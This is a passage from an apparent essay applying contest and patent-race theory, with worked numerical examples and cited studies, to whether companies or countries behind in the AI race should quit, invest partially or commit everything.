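Neither side can do better by choosing a different amount. For the laggard, spending 5, 20 or 33.3 units is no better or worse than quitting, and spending more than 33.3 would lose money even if the laggard won. So even in a contest where the highest effort always wins, spending everything is never better for the laggard than spending a little, and it is much worse if the laggard has a large budget.

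The answer changes if the laggard can see the leader's effort before choosing its own. It should then slightly exceed the leader's effort if that costs less than 100, and otherwise quit, since any smaller effort is certain to lose. Much of the intuition behind the all-or-nothing claim probably comes from imagining this case, in which the leader's effort is visible and fixed. AI companies publish some of their spending but keep much of their research secret, so laggards know only roughly what they would have to beat.

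The highest effort doesn't have to win every time for these results to hold. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, found that a wider class of contests has an equilibrium with the same expected payoffs as the all-pay auction. Wang used their method to show that, for any r of 2 or more, a laggard with three times the leader's costs stays out two times in three and gains nothing on average. Upsets can still be fairly common in these contests. When r is 2, a competitor that makes half its rival's effort wins one time in five.

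### Head starts

So far the leader has had lower costs but has started from zero like everyone else. A competitor may also start with assets such as trained models, data or a working supply of chips. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) treats a head start as a score that a player has before making any effort. Unlike a cost advantage, which applies to every unit of effort, a head start is a fixed gap that the laggard must close before it can win.

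If the leader in the all-pay auction has a head start of 20 units, the laggard must spend more than 20 to have any chance of winning, and it still can't sensibly spend more than 33.3. In equilibrium it stays out 87% of the time, up from 67% without the head start. When it enters, it wins 80% of the time, because the leader relies on its head start alone 60% of the time and rarely adds much otherwise. On average, the leader spends 2.7 and the laggard 3.6.

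Siegel found a similar reversal. Stronger players spend more when players differ only in how much they value a prize, but less when everyone values the prizes equally and players differ in their head starts. A leader may therefore be spending little because it is comfortably ahead, in which case a laggard that copies its budget will lose.

If the head start is 33.3 or more, the laggard quits for certain, because drawing level would cost at least as much as the prize is worth. The leader can then win without spending anything. Anyone who thinks of a race as an all-pay auction can therefore ask whether catching up would be worth the cost if winning were then guaranteed. If not, the laggard should leave, however large its budget.

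A head start discourages the laggard less in a raffle. With r at 1, a head start of up to 18.75 units changes nothing for the laggard in the running example, who still puts in 6.25, because the leader wanted 18.75 in total anyway and just does less new work. A head start of 25 cuts the laggard's optimal effort to 3.9. At 33.3 the laggard quits here as well.

Head starts can also affect what people build. Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied people who produce something and must then win a contest to keep it. Depending on the size of the incumbent's advantage, making investment more productive can lead them to invest less, partly because a more valuable prize is also more worth fighting over.

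With more than two competitors, something close to the all-or-nothing claim does appear. Siegel analysed a contest with three players and two equal prizes, in which the strongest player has the largest head start and the weakest has none. If the middle player's head start is small, the weakest player can compete at a modest level for one prize, or at a high level for both. If it is large, the modest option disappears, and the weakest player either invests nothing or competes harder than its stronger rivals do when they compete. Siegel calls this "all-or-nothing" behaviour. It depends on two strong opponents who are both well ahead, and on a rule that always gives the prizes to the highest scores.

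### Who enters a race to build AGI?

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied contest theory to AI. In their model, teams pay for research and development whether or not they win. They concluded that if the winner takes all, only the most competitive teams will take part. They thought the number of competing teams was unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so difficult to build. They welcomed this because they expected each extra team to make AGI harder to control.

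Baye and colleagues show that when three or more players in an all-pay auction all differ in strength, only the two strongest bid. If a competitor with a unit cost of 4 joined the running example, it would therefore stay out. Even in a raffle, weak competitors may do best to stay out when there are several leaders. Two leaders with unit costs of 1 put in 25 units each. A newcomer's first unit would then be worth 2, so the laggard with a unit cost of 3, which was right to compete against one leader, should quit when it faces two. Against three equal leaders, any laggard whose unit cost is more than 1.5 times theirs should stay out.

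This is a serious point in favour of quitting, because the AI frontier has several leaders. It does not support spending everything, and the laggards it rules out would gain nothing by spending more. It also depends on the loser getting nothing. Gul described dozens of Chinese companies, far more competitors than a winner-takes-all model predicts. Some may be making a mistake, but most are more likely competing for customers, skills and government support, which they can win without reaching AGI first.

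Naudé and Dimitri considered such rewards, which they call intermediate prizes. They found that an intermediate prize would raise investment and improve the quality of the eventual AGI, but would also make it more likely that somebody builds one, which makes public control more urgent. For a laggard, such a prize works like the second prize that only ticket holders could receive.

To discourage racing, they recommended taxing AI and using public procurement, in which governments buy the research they want. In the running example, a tax that halved the value of winning would halve both competitors' efforts and leave the laggard's chance of winning at 25%. A tax would drive teams out only if entering had a fixed cost, or if it fell more heavily on some teams than others.

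### Does the all-pay auction justify heavy AI spending?

One partly correct defense of the sums AI companies spend is that the race to AGI is an all-pay auction, where overspending is rational. Suppose two equally strong companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each picks an amount at random between 0 and 100, so together they spend 100 on average. In half of such races they spend more than the prize is worth, although neither has made a mistake.

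But no company in that example ever spends more than 100, and each expects only to break even, so its shareholders would do just as well if it had never entered. The argument can explain why an industry's total spending sometimes exceeds the value of the prize. It can't justify a budget so large that the company would lose money even if it won, and it gives an investor no reason to prefer a large stake to a small one.

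Baye and colleagues show that competitors' total spending uses up the whole prize only when the two strongest value it equally, after allowing for differences in ability. In the running example, where the laggard has three times the leader's costs, the two spend a combined average of only 33.3 on a prize of 100. If the leading AI companies are far ahead of the rest, as people who tell laggards to quit usually believe, the all-pay auction predicts that everyone else will hold back and the leader will make large profits.

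Choices that are rational for each company can still be bad for all of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. An investor who hears that heavy spending is rational should therefore ask what each company would gain by spending less while its rivals kept spending as before. In the all-pay auction, a company that spent less would be no worse off on average.

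## When small investments are wasted

In Tullock's formula, even a tiny effort has some chance of winning, but some projects produce nothing until spending reaches a threshold. A chip factory that runs out of money halfway through construction makes no chips, and its owner doesn't get the money back. If a race contains such a threshold, part of the all-or-nothing claim is true.

### Nothing or enough

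Suppose a single laggard knows that a project will succeed if the laggard spends at least 40 units on it and fail otherwise. Success is worth 100, and each unit costs 1. Spending 10 loses 10, and spending 39 loses 39. Spending 40 gains 60, and spending 41 gains only 59, because the extra unit buys nothing. If success were worth less than 40, the laggard should quit.

For this project, a half-hearted effort is worse than none, so a laggard should invest either nothing or the 40 units needed to reach the threshold. A laggard that has 500 units and decides to invest should keep the other 460. The threshold justifies a choice between nothing and everything only if the laggard has exactly 40 units.

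### The smallest useful stake

Most thresholds are blurred. Small sums are nearly useless, larger ones start to work, and very large ones add little. Suppose the chance of success after spending x units is

x² / (x² + 1600)

This is Tullock's formula with r at 2 and the rival's effort fixed at 40. The prize in the table is worth 100.

| Units spent | Chance of success | Percentage points per unit | Expected gain |
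|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.59 | −4.1 |
| 20 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 36% | 1.20 | 6 |
| 40 | 50% | 1.25 | 10 |
| 48 | 59% | 1.23 | 11 |
| 80 | 80% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 86.2% | 0.86 | −13.8 |

The chance of success per unit invested is x / (x² + 1600), which is highest at 40 units. This is the smallest positive investment that can be rational for a laggard who could afford more. It gives the laggard an even chance of success, so the prize must be worth at least 80 to cover the cost. If the prize is worth less, no investment would cover its cost, and the laggard should quit. If it is worth more than 80, the laggard should invest more than 40 units, because the fortieth unit still brings in more than it costs. The best amount is about 48 units for a prize of 100 and about 98 for a prize of 400.

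The size of the prize doesn't affect the smallest useful stake, so a laggard that knows the shape of the curve can work out that stake while people are still arguing about what winning is worth. Returns on this curve begin to diminish at about 23 units, but stopping between 23 and 40 is still a mistake because the laggard has paid for the poor early units and not yet bought enough of the good ones. The exception, as before, is a laggard that can't afford 40, which should either spend all it has or quit.

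Srivastava and Bullo (2011), in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, proved in general that for S-shaped curves and a constant unit cost, the best amount is either zero or a point on the flattening part of the curve. It drops suddenly to zero when the unit cost passes a critical level. With a prize of 100, that level is 1.25. A 20% rise in the laggard's costs would reduce its best effort from 48 units to about 42, while a 30% rise would make it quit. A government that uses export controls to slow a rival could therefore see little effect for a long time before the rival suddenly quits.

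Srivastava and Bullo had in mind a security guard with limited time to check several camera feeds. If the feeds are all alike, the guard should divide the time equally among some of them and may have to ignore the rest. The same reasoning applies to a laggard with 120 units to spend and a dozen identical projects on the curve above. Spending 40 on each of three projects brings 1.5 successes on average, compared with 0.7 from spending 10 on each of the twelve and 0.9 from spending all 120 on one.

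### When the rival sets the threshold

The amount needed can also depend on what the leader spends. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, rather than on their ratio as in Tullock's formula. Each unit of effort the laggard adds then raises its chance of winning by more than the previous unit did, until the two sides are equal. A laggard that pays the same for every unit and has enough money should therefore either put in at least as much effort as the leader or put in nothing.

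Of these models, Hirshleifer's best supports telling a laggard to match the leader or leave. He was thinking partly of battles, where an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. In one of his examples, victory is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side invests about 66 units and the second invests nothing, but the second still keeps a 6.7% chance of winning, or a 6.7% share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought his formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors, where the loser need not lose everything.

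### When nobody knows where the threshold is

An investor may know that a minimum exists without knowing what it is. Whether spending a moderate sum is a sensible hedge then depends on which minimums are likely.

Suppose each unit of investment costs 1, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 80 units. Each unit up to 80 then adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of success. If success is worth 100, each unit is worth 1.25, so the laggard should buy all 80. If success is worth 70, each unit is worth less than it costs, so the laggard should buy none. If the range instead runs from 40 to 80, moderate investments have even worse returns. If success is worth 100, spending 60 loses 10 on average, while spending 80 gains 20.

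Now suppose that low thresholds are the most likely, so that spending x units gives a 1 − e^(−x/30) chance of success. The first unit adds about 3.3 percentage points, and each later one adds less. If the prize is worth 100 units, the laggard should spend about 36, for a 70% chance of success and an expected gain of 34. Spending 80 would raise the chance to 93% but cut the expected gain to 13.

If the threshold probably lies in the middle, the curve is S-shaped again, and investments below a certain size aren't worth making. So uncertainty about the threshold doesn't by itself justify partial investment. Someone who recommends a modest sum because nobody knows how much is needed should explain why a modest sum is especially likely to be enough.

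These results assume that the laggard commits its money in advance. If it can instead spend one unit at a time and stop as soon as the project works, it saves whatever it would have spent beyond the threshold. With a threshold anywhere from 0 to 80, it would spend 40 on average, so a prize of 70 would justify starting. It should then be willing to spend up to 80, because each failure makes the next unit more likely to succeed. Even on the curve where low thresholds are more likely, it should continue past 36 if the project hasn't worked, since every further unit has the same chance of succeeding as the first.

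### Several contributors

Several laggards together may be able to reach a threshold that none could reach alone. They would be funding what economists call a step-level public good, which benefits everyone in the group but exists only if contributions reach a minimum. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied a version in which each member either makes a fixed contribution or contributes nothing.

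Suppose five countries behind the AI frontier could each put 15 units into a joint laboratory. The laboratory needs three contributions and is worth 50 to every country, including those that don't pay. If exactly three contribute, none of them wants to withdraw, since that would save 15 but lose 50, and a fourth contribution would add nothing. If nobody contributes, no country wants to start, because a single contribution would be wasted. Whether investing 15 units is worthwhile therefore depends on what the other four countries do.

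Each country would also rather be one of the two that don't pay, which gives all of them a reason to wait. If they decide separately, in one equilibrium each contributes with a probability of about 66%, and the laboratory goes unbuilt 22% of the time. In another, the probability of contributing is about 34%, and the laboratory goes unbuilt 78% of the time. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that promising to refund contributions if the project falls short can help. In the first equilibrium, this promise would raise each country's probability of contributing to about 69% and cut the failure rate to 17%.

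Feige (2016), in *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games*, describes such games as coordination problems, in which giving nothing is safe and contributing is worthwhile only if enough others contribute too. When players can choose how much to give, they also have to agree on each person's share. In the two-player game in *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026), any pair of contributions that adds up exactly to the threshold is an equilibrium, and so is both players giving nothing.

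Experimenters have studied such games since the late 1970s, and some later versions concern preventing dangerous climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes one in which six people with €40 each had ten rounds to collect €120. Even when falling short carried a 90% risk of losing their remaining money, only about half the groups succeeded. Most of the groups that failed missed the target by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so they gave up nearly €120 without reducing their risk.

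Groups can do much better if they know the threshold. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold, but that uncertainty was generally harmful. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) let players make proposals and pledges before they paid, and gave some groups better information halfway through. They also described an earlier experiment, from Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, which varied the width of the uncertain range. The table adds Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a larger follow-up with 750 people.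 Where Hurlstone and colleagues gave players only a range, the table counts the groups that reached its midpoint.

| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | Exactly 120 | 90% |
| | Between 0 and 240 | 30% |
| | The same, then between 84 and 156 | 40% |
| | The same, then between 108 and 132 | 70% |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | Exactly 150 | 80% |
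| | Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| | Between 140 and 160, or a wider range | 0% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, follow-up | Exactly 100 | 100% |
| | Exactly 150 | 64% |
| | Between 100 and 200 | 28% |

In the 2025 experiment, uncertainty about the threshold reduced the average group's contributions by only 15%, from $119 to $101, but the success rate fell by two-thirds. Knowing the exact threshold helps less when the threshold is high. In the follow-up, a known threshold of 150 required three-quarters of the players' money, and more than a third of the groups fell short.

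Hurlstone and colleagues also calculated that, in theory, a single owner of all six players' money would contribute about $107 under the widest range, while six self-interested players would contribute only about $11 between them. The single owner's investment is partial, although every threshold was equally likely, because the prize is the players' unspent money, which each contribution reduces. The real groups came much closer to $107, but many still fell short of $120. The theoretical paper *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* found that an uncertain cost often leaves a discrete public good underfunded in every equilibrium.

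The players were strangers playing for small sums to avoid a loss, and they had no rival who would gain if they failed. Two of the experiments had only ten groups in each condition, so the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. The pledges also weren't binding, whereas governments can sign contracts. Still, a laggard that joins a pool should find out what the project needs before paying, and make sure it will get its money back if the pool falls short.

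### Lower thresholds for lesser goals

A laggard that can't reach the threshold for winning may be able to choose an easier goal. The best-known case is minimum nuclear deterrence, in which a country aims only to deter an attack and builds just enough weapons to survive one and do terrible damage in return. To win a nuclear war, it would have to destroy most of its rival's weapons, so the number it needed would grow with the rival's arsenal.

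*How Much is Enough?* (Burr 2009) collects documents from the late 1950s, when Admiral Arleigh Burke, the US Navy's senior officer, argued for such a policy. Burke thought that about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each would be enough, alongside some bombers and land-based missiles. A 1957 Navy report estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Defense Department analysts later found diminishing returns at higher numbers too. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* gives their estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15% of the Soviet population and destroy 59% of Soviet industry, and that another 100 would add 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage.

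The smaller goal of being able to retaliate also requires a minimum investment, because weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground can't be used to strike back. Burke wanted submarines because they were so hard to find.

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, rejected minimum deterrence in 1961, though years later he argued that 400 weapons were enough. The Air Force wanted enough missiles to attack Soviet forces, and one official study concluded that minimum deterrence didn't pose a credible enough threat. The two superpowers produced more than 70,000 warheads, while China and France made partial investments, building relatively small forces and maintaining them for decades.

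Analysts disagree about whether China still follows minimum deterrence. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that China has 620 warheads (Choi 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*), about 5% of the world total of 12,187 (SIPRI 2026). But China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington believe China is trying to reach parity quickly. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size of the force has always depended on whom China's leaders see as the main adversary. If so, China may have kept the same goal while the threshold for reaching it rose.

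Countries can also pursue lesser goals in AI. Running good models in a country's hospitals takes far less investment than building the best model in the world. Deterrence is unusual, though, because a small force can cancel much of a larger one's advantage. A second-rate AI model may not protect its owner in the same way.

### Thresholds without evidence

A leader's AI budget shows what was enough for that leader, which may be more than the minimum needed. It also includes the cost of failed experiments and of competing with other leaders. People who tell laggards not to bother with AI often point to the billions that leaders spend, but they need other evidence that a threshold exists. Competitors who spent less are better evidence. Xiaomi's quick success on OpenRouter suggests that a phone maker could afford to attract users, though it isn't evidence of what reaching AGI would cost.

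Fear of a rival can also lead people to set the threshold too high. President Eisenhower worried about building too many weapons, but Burr recounts that he supported a large missile force because he was unsure what the Soviet Union had. Many in Washington believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, a fear Burr calls exaggerated.

If a threshold is real, competitors who spent slightly less than it should have done much worse than those who spent slightly more, or there should be a physical reason why a smaller project can't work, as with the unfinished chip factory. If results improve steadily from the first dollar spent, there is no threshold to justify staying out.

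## Can the gap still be closed?

In the contests so far, each competitor made a single decision and then somebody won. Most technology races last for years, and the competitors can see roughly who is ahead and change their spending as they go. This matters for premise 3, that the gap will soon be permanent and a laggard must act now or never. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied such races with models in which the first company to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get little or nothing. In some of these models a tiny lead ends the race, while in others the laggard works harder than the leader.

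### When a tiny lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes the most discouraging case. Two companies do research at the same fixed pace, and each company's chance of making the discovery on any given day rises with the total time it has spent on the research. One company starts slightly earlier, so its daily chance stays higher as long as it keeps going, though the other could still get lucky and win. The prize is large enough to pay for one research programme, but if both companies raced to the end, each would expect to lose money.

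The late starter should then quit at once, even if it started only a day late and would have almost as good a chance of winning. Suppose both companies kept going. Research loses money early on and pays later, so both companies' prospects improve with experience. The early starter will be the first to expect a profit even against an active rival. From then on it will never leave, so the late starter, which still expects a loss, has to quit. Both companies can foresee this, so the late starter quits at the outset to save its money, which economists call preemption.

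The argument works only if the prize can't pay for two programmes, because otherwise both companies stay in, whoever is ahead. It also assumes that neither company can bind itself in advance. If the late starter could irrevocably commit to racing to the end, the early starter would do better to leave. This may be the best theoretical case for a late starter to go all in, but the commitment works only if the rival believes it, as with the leader's data-centre announcement earlier.

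Above all, preemption requires that the follower can never become the favourite. A follower can become the favourite by leapfrogging, which means passing the leader without first drawing level step by step. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In one, the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A less experienced company might get lucky with the preliminary invention and start on the design while the leader is still stuck on the first stage. The leader may then quit. A follower can therefore have good reason to stay in for a while, or even until the end, although the prize still can't cover the cost of two full programmes.

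The other way to close the gap is through secrecy. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a company can advance one step for 5 or two steps for 12. Each learns what its rival did only after the period ends. A leader with one step to go would rather pay 5 than 12, but then a follower one step behind could take two steps unseen and tie for the prize. In equilibrium, the leader therefore pays for the double step 76% of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 14% of the time. A follower two steps behind can't catch up in one hidden move, so it quits.

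Getting two steps ahead is therefore worth a lot. Two companies that are level with eight steps to go will each spend 48 for an even chance of winning 100, an expected gain of only 2. A company without a rival would spend 40 on the same eight steps and gain 60.

If companies learned of each other's moves twice as quickly, the largest gap at which a follower would stay in the race would halve. With no delay, any lead would end the race. A follower is therefore better placed when the leader can't watch it closely, as in AI, where companies keep much of their research secret.

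Later models added more chance and produced a milder result. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behaviour in the first stage at most. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where progress is uncertain, the follower still makes some effort, though less than the leader, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports the same pattern in a two-stage race. This is the discouragement effect again, but caused by being behind rather than by having higher costs.

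### A best-of-three race

A small example shows how much the discouragement effect depends on luck. Two companies compete over up to three rounds, and the first to win two gets 100. Each unit of effort costs either company 1.

Suppose first that the company that makes more effort always wins the round. If each company has won once, the third round is an all-pay auction for 100, in which equal competitors spend 50 each on average and expect to gain nothing. The company that lost the first round therefore expects no gain from winning the second and forcing a third, so it gives up and the leader wins without trying. Since the first round decides who gets the 100, each company spends 50 on it on average.

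*Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) proves that this happens in longer races too. When the competitors are equal and only the final prize counts, whoever falls one round behind gives up. It also shows that this changes when each round has its own prize, such as a product the company can sell or a method it can use elsewhere. If each round is worth 25 in itself, the laggard enters the second round 20% of the time.

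Now suppose each round is a raffle. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, worked out the equilibrium for this case. If the companies are level after two rounds, each spends 25 on the third and expects to gain 25. The laggard therefore has a reason to spend in the second round, because winning it is worth 25. Winning it is worth 75 to the leader, the difference between having the prize and having to play a third round. The laggard spends 4.7 units and the leader 14.1.

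| How each round works | Prize per round | Leader's effort in round 2 | Laggard's effort in round 2 | Laggard's chance of winning round 2 | Laggard's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effort wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Highest effort wins | 25 | 12.5 on average | 2.5 on average | 10% | 5% |
| Raffle | 0 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Raffle | 25 | 22.0 | 13.2 | 37.5% | 18.8% |

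In the raffle without round prizes, the laggard's 4.7 units bring an expected gain of about 1.6. If it matched the leader's 14.1 units, it would lose about 1.6 on average, so quitting would be better than matching. If it wins the second round, though, it should raise its effort to 25. The right plan is a small investment now and a much larger one later, on condition that the gap has closed. (The people in the experiment by Mago and colleagues spent far more than 4.7 when they were behind.)

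A competitor who is further behind sometimes tries harder. In a longer race where the highest effort wins and each round is worth 25, Konrad and Kovenock's formulas give a laggard an average effort of 2.5 when one round behind, but 12.5 when two or more rounds behind. At one round behind, the leader is defending a lead worth 100, while the laggard is competing for only 25. At two rounds behind, the leader would still be ahead after losing the next round, so both compete only for the 25 and each wins half the time.

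The competitor who is behind may even be the favourite. When there are no round prizes, the favourite is the company with the lower figure when the number of rounds it still has to win is multiplied by its cost per unit. A company that needs three more wins at a unit cost of 1 scores 3, and a rival that needs two more at a unit cost of 2 scores 4. With a prize of 100, the company that is behind expects to gain 50 and its rival expects nothing. To tell which of two AI companies is the favourite, one therefore has to know what each pays for a month of progress as well as how many months separate their models.

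### What keeps a laggard in the race

In most of these models, a company that has spent two years on a stage without completing it is no closer to finishing than one that began yesterday. Doraszelski (2003) dropped this assumption in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. In that model, a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on both its current spending and the knowledge it has built up, some of which it gradually loses as staff leave and forget. The model's two companies are identical except for their starting knowledge.

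If knowledge has diminishing or constant returns, the follower spends more than the leader. The leader's past work already gives it a good chance of success, so it can ease off, while the follower still has to build up the knowledge it lacks. If knowledge has increasing returns, the follower spends less than the leader at first, and outspends it only once their combined knowledge is large enough.

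Doraszelski also found that when a rival's knowledge grows, a company that knows little should cut its spending, but one that already knows a lot should raise it, even if it is behind. For the second company, the race will probably end soon, so it won't have to sustain the higher spending for long. Companies are more inclined to raise spending in response when the prize is large. Anyone who calls the AI prize enormous but tells laggards to give up should explain why this wouldn't apply.

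The results come from numerical solutions, and in the main examples the loser receives a fifth of the winner's prize, so the laggard gains something even if it finishes second. The model also leaves out the runaway loop that worries people about AI. The closest case it covers is increasing returns, where the follower does hold back early on. For ordinary research, whether a laggard should persist depends largely on whether its past work, such as a company's data and software, remains useful or it would have to start each stage afresh.

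A laggard can also learn from the leader's success. In *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019), two companies must complete a research stage and then a development stage, but neither knows whether the project is possible. Every failure makes both more pessimistic. When one completes the research stage, the other learns that it can be done, but also that it has fallen behind.

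Suppose the prize is 100, each period of work costs 2, and a company has a 10% chance per period of completing its current stage if the project is possible. By Dosis and Muthoo's formula, the laggard should stay in if the prize is worth more than about 65, whereas a company with no rival would need only 40. With a prize of 100, the laggard should therefore stay, for an expected gain of about 8. If it were still unsure whether the project was possible, it would need to believe the chance was at least 56% to continue. A laggard that put the chance at 50% would therefore quit without the leader's success but stay after it, because that success shows the project is possible.

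Physicists reacted this way in the late 1980s. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported that certain ceramics might conduct electricity without resistance at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which was higher than had seemed possible. Other researchers soon reached about 90 degrees, and hundreds of scientists joined the race.

In the numerical example, the leader's position is worth about 61 if the laggard stays and 80 if it leaves. A leader would therefore like to hide a breakthrough when the prize is large enough to keep its rival in, and to announce it when the news would drive the rival out. For an AI laggard, the release of a better model shows that the capability is possible but provides much less evidence about whether the next one is.

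### Gambling before giving up

A laggard that stays in the race may have to change what it works on. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each competitor can work steadily or take a risky approach that may put it far ahead or set it back. At each moment, the leader has some chance of winning, and the follower has none until it takes the lead.

A follower in this model always takes the risky approach, however poor its average result, until the gap becomes too wide and it quits. If both competitors worked steadily, the gap would never change, and the follower would be paying to stay in a race it couldn't win. It stays only because the risky approach might put it in front. Without a risky approach, even a tiny lead ends the race, as in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

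The equations also give the point at which the follower should quit. Suppose the prize is 100, staying in costs 10 a year, and money loses 5% of its value for each year of waiting. Whoever leads makes the winning discovery after two years on average. The gamble is no faster on average than steady work, but over a year it typically leaves a competitor about a year ahead of or behind where steady work would have put it. The follower should then keep gambling until it is about 1.6 years behind, and quit at that point. If the prize were 200, it should quit at about 2.2 years behind. If the prize were still 100 but the gamble's typical swing were half a year, it should quit at about 0.8 years behind.

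In Liu's model, a competitor pays the same 10 a year whether or not it gambles, so a desperate follower takes more risk without spending more, though people may mistake this for going all in. An AI laggard might put its usual budget into an unproven way of training models instead of copying the leader's approach on a smaller scale. It might also gamble by skipping safety tests, which would put part of the risk on other people.

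Leaders sometimes gamble too. If the risky approach is slightly better on average than steady work, the leader avoids it in a close race but takes it when the follower is close to quitting, hoping to drive the follower out. If the risky approach is much better on average, both competitors take it throughout the race.

A prize for second place can keep the follower from ever reaching its quitting point. In an extended version of the model, where the follower has some chance of winning from behind, Liu asked how an organiser with a fixed budget should divide the prize money to keep both competitors in for as long as possible. The winner should get everything if the budget is small, but a large budget should be divided almost equally, so that neither competitor has a reason to leave. Like the earlier prize for ticket holders, the second prize goes only to a competitor that stays.

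### Paying to find out

A laggard often doesn't know whether it can close the gap, but can find out fairly cheaply. Suppose it puts the chance at 20%. Early work, such as training a small model by a new method, costs 5 and will show whether the gap can be closed. The full project needs this work anyway and costs another 30. It has a 60% chance of winning 100 if the gap can be closed, and will fail if it can't.

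Committing all 35 at once returns 12 on average, a net loss of 23. Quitting gives 0. If the laggard instead spends 5 and continues only if the result is good, it has a 20% chance of reaching a project that costs another 30 and returns 60 on average. That chance is worth 6, so after subtracting the initial 5, staging the investment gains 1 on average.

This plan usually looks like a failure, because it loses 5 in 80% of cases and 35 in another 8%. It gains 65 in the remaining 12%. A laggard that follows this plan is being sensible when it starts a project and drops it, but an outsider might conclude that the early money was wasted or that the laggard should have tried harder.

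The gain of 1 is also easily lost. If the early work wrongly gave a good result in 10% of the cases where the gap couldn't close, the laggard would sometimes spend 30 on a hopeless project, and the plan would lose 1.4 on average. The plan makes sense only if the early work is cheap and fairly accurate and the laggard is willing to stop. A laggard that would continue whatever the result has in effect committed all 35 at the start.

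Stopping is difficult partly because past spending can't be recovered, so at each stage a rational competitor compares only the further cost with the further gain. Konrad and Kovenock show that in a close race where each side needs several wins, a competitor can end up spending several times what the prize is worth, though on average it never spends more than the prize is worth. A laggard that invests in stages may therefore, in an unlucky run, spend more than it would have agreed to at the start.

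### When waiting forfeits the race

In the example, the laggard loses nothing by waiting for the result. If the leader extends its lead in that time, the staged plan gets worse. The next table compares the plans when the laggard's chance of winning the full project stays at 60% and when waiting cuts it to 45%.

| Plan | Average gain if the gap can close with 20% probability | Average gain if it can close with 80% probability |
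|---|---|---|
| Quit | 0 | 0 |
| Commit all 35 at once | −23 | 13 |
| Spend 5, then decide, with nothing lost by waiting | 1 | 19 |
| Spend 5, then decide, if waiting cuts the chance of winning to 45% | −2 | 7 |

When delay is harmful, a laggard does best to commit everything the project needs at once if it can probably close the gap, and to quit if it probably can't. People who say "now or never" have the first case in mind. Urgency alone therefore doesn't favour going all in. The laggard must also have good reason to think it can catch up.

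Economists have analysed the same conflict in their work on real options, which are opportunities to invest now or later. An investor who can't undo a decision often does well to wait, even when investing now would be profitable, because conditions may change. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (1999) applied this to two companies considering research toward the same patent.

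Suppose it costs 30 to start the research, success takes five years on average, and the interest rate is 5%. The value of the patent fluctuates by about 20% a year with no upward trend. Investing breaks even if the patent is worth 37.5, but by Weeds's formula, a company without a rival should wait until the patent is worth about 70. If a rival could take the whole opportunity simply by investing first, each company would want to invest just before the other. This fear of preemption would remove the entire value of waiting, and both would be ready to invest at 37.5.

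In most research, however, starting first doesn't guarantee finishing first. Weeds found that when discovery depends on chance, waiting keeps some of its value. Two rivals may even wait longer than a single company would, because each knows that if it starts, the other will follow at once and both will pay for an expensive race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end. A laggard that hurries because it fears a race could therefore start one.

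## What laggards do in experiments and in industry

The models so far describe what a rational laggard would do. Real laggards may be stubborn, frightened or badly informed, and some don't know they are behind. Their behaviour can show whether laggards really do either quit or commit everything, and what happens to those that do neither, but it can't prove that partial investment is wise, since people can make the same mistake repeatedly.

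Evidence on how laggards behave comes from laboratory experiments and company records. Experimenters can observe every participant, including those who give up almost immediately, but the sums are small and the rules are invented. Company records involve real money and real rivals, but they include few of the companies that gave up early.

### Followers who should have quit

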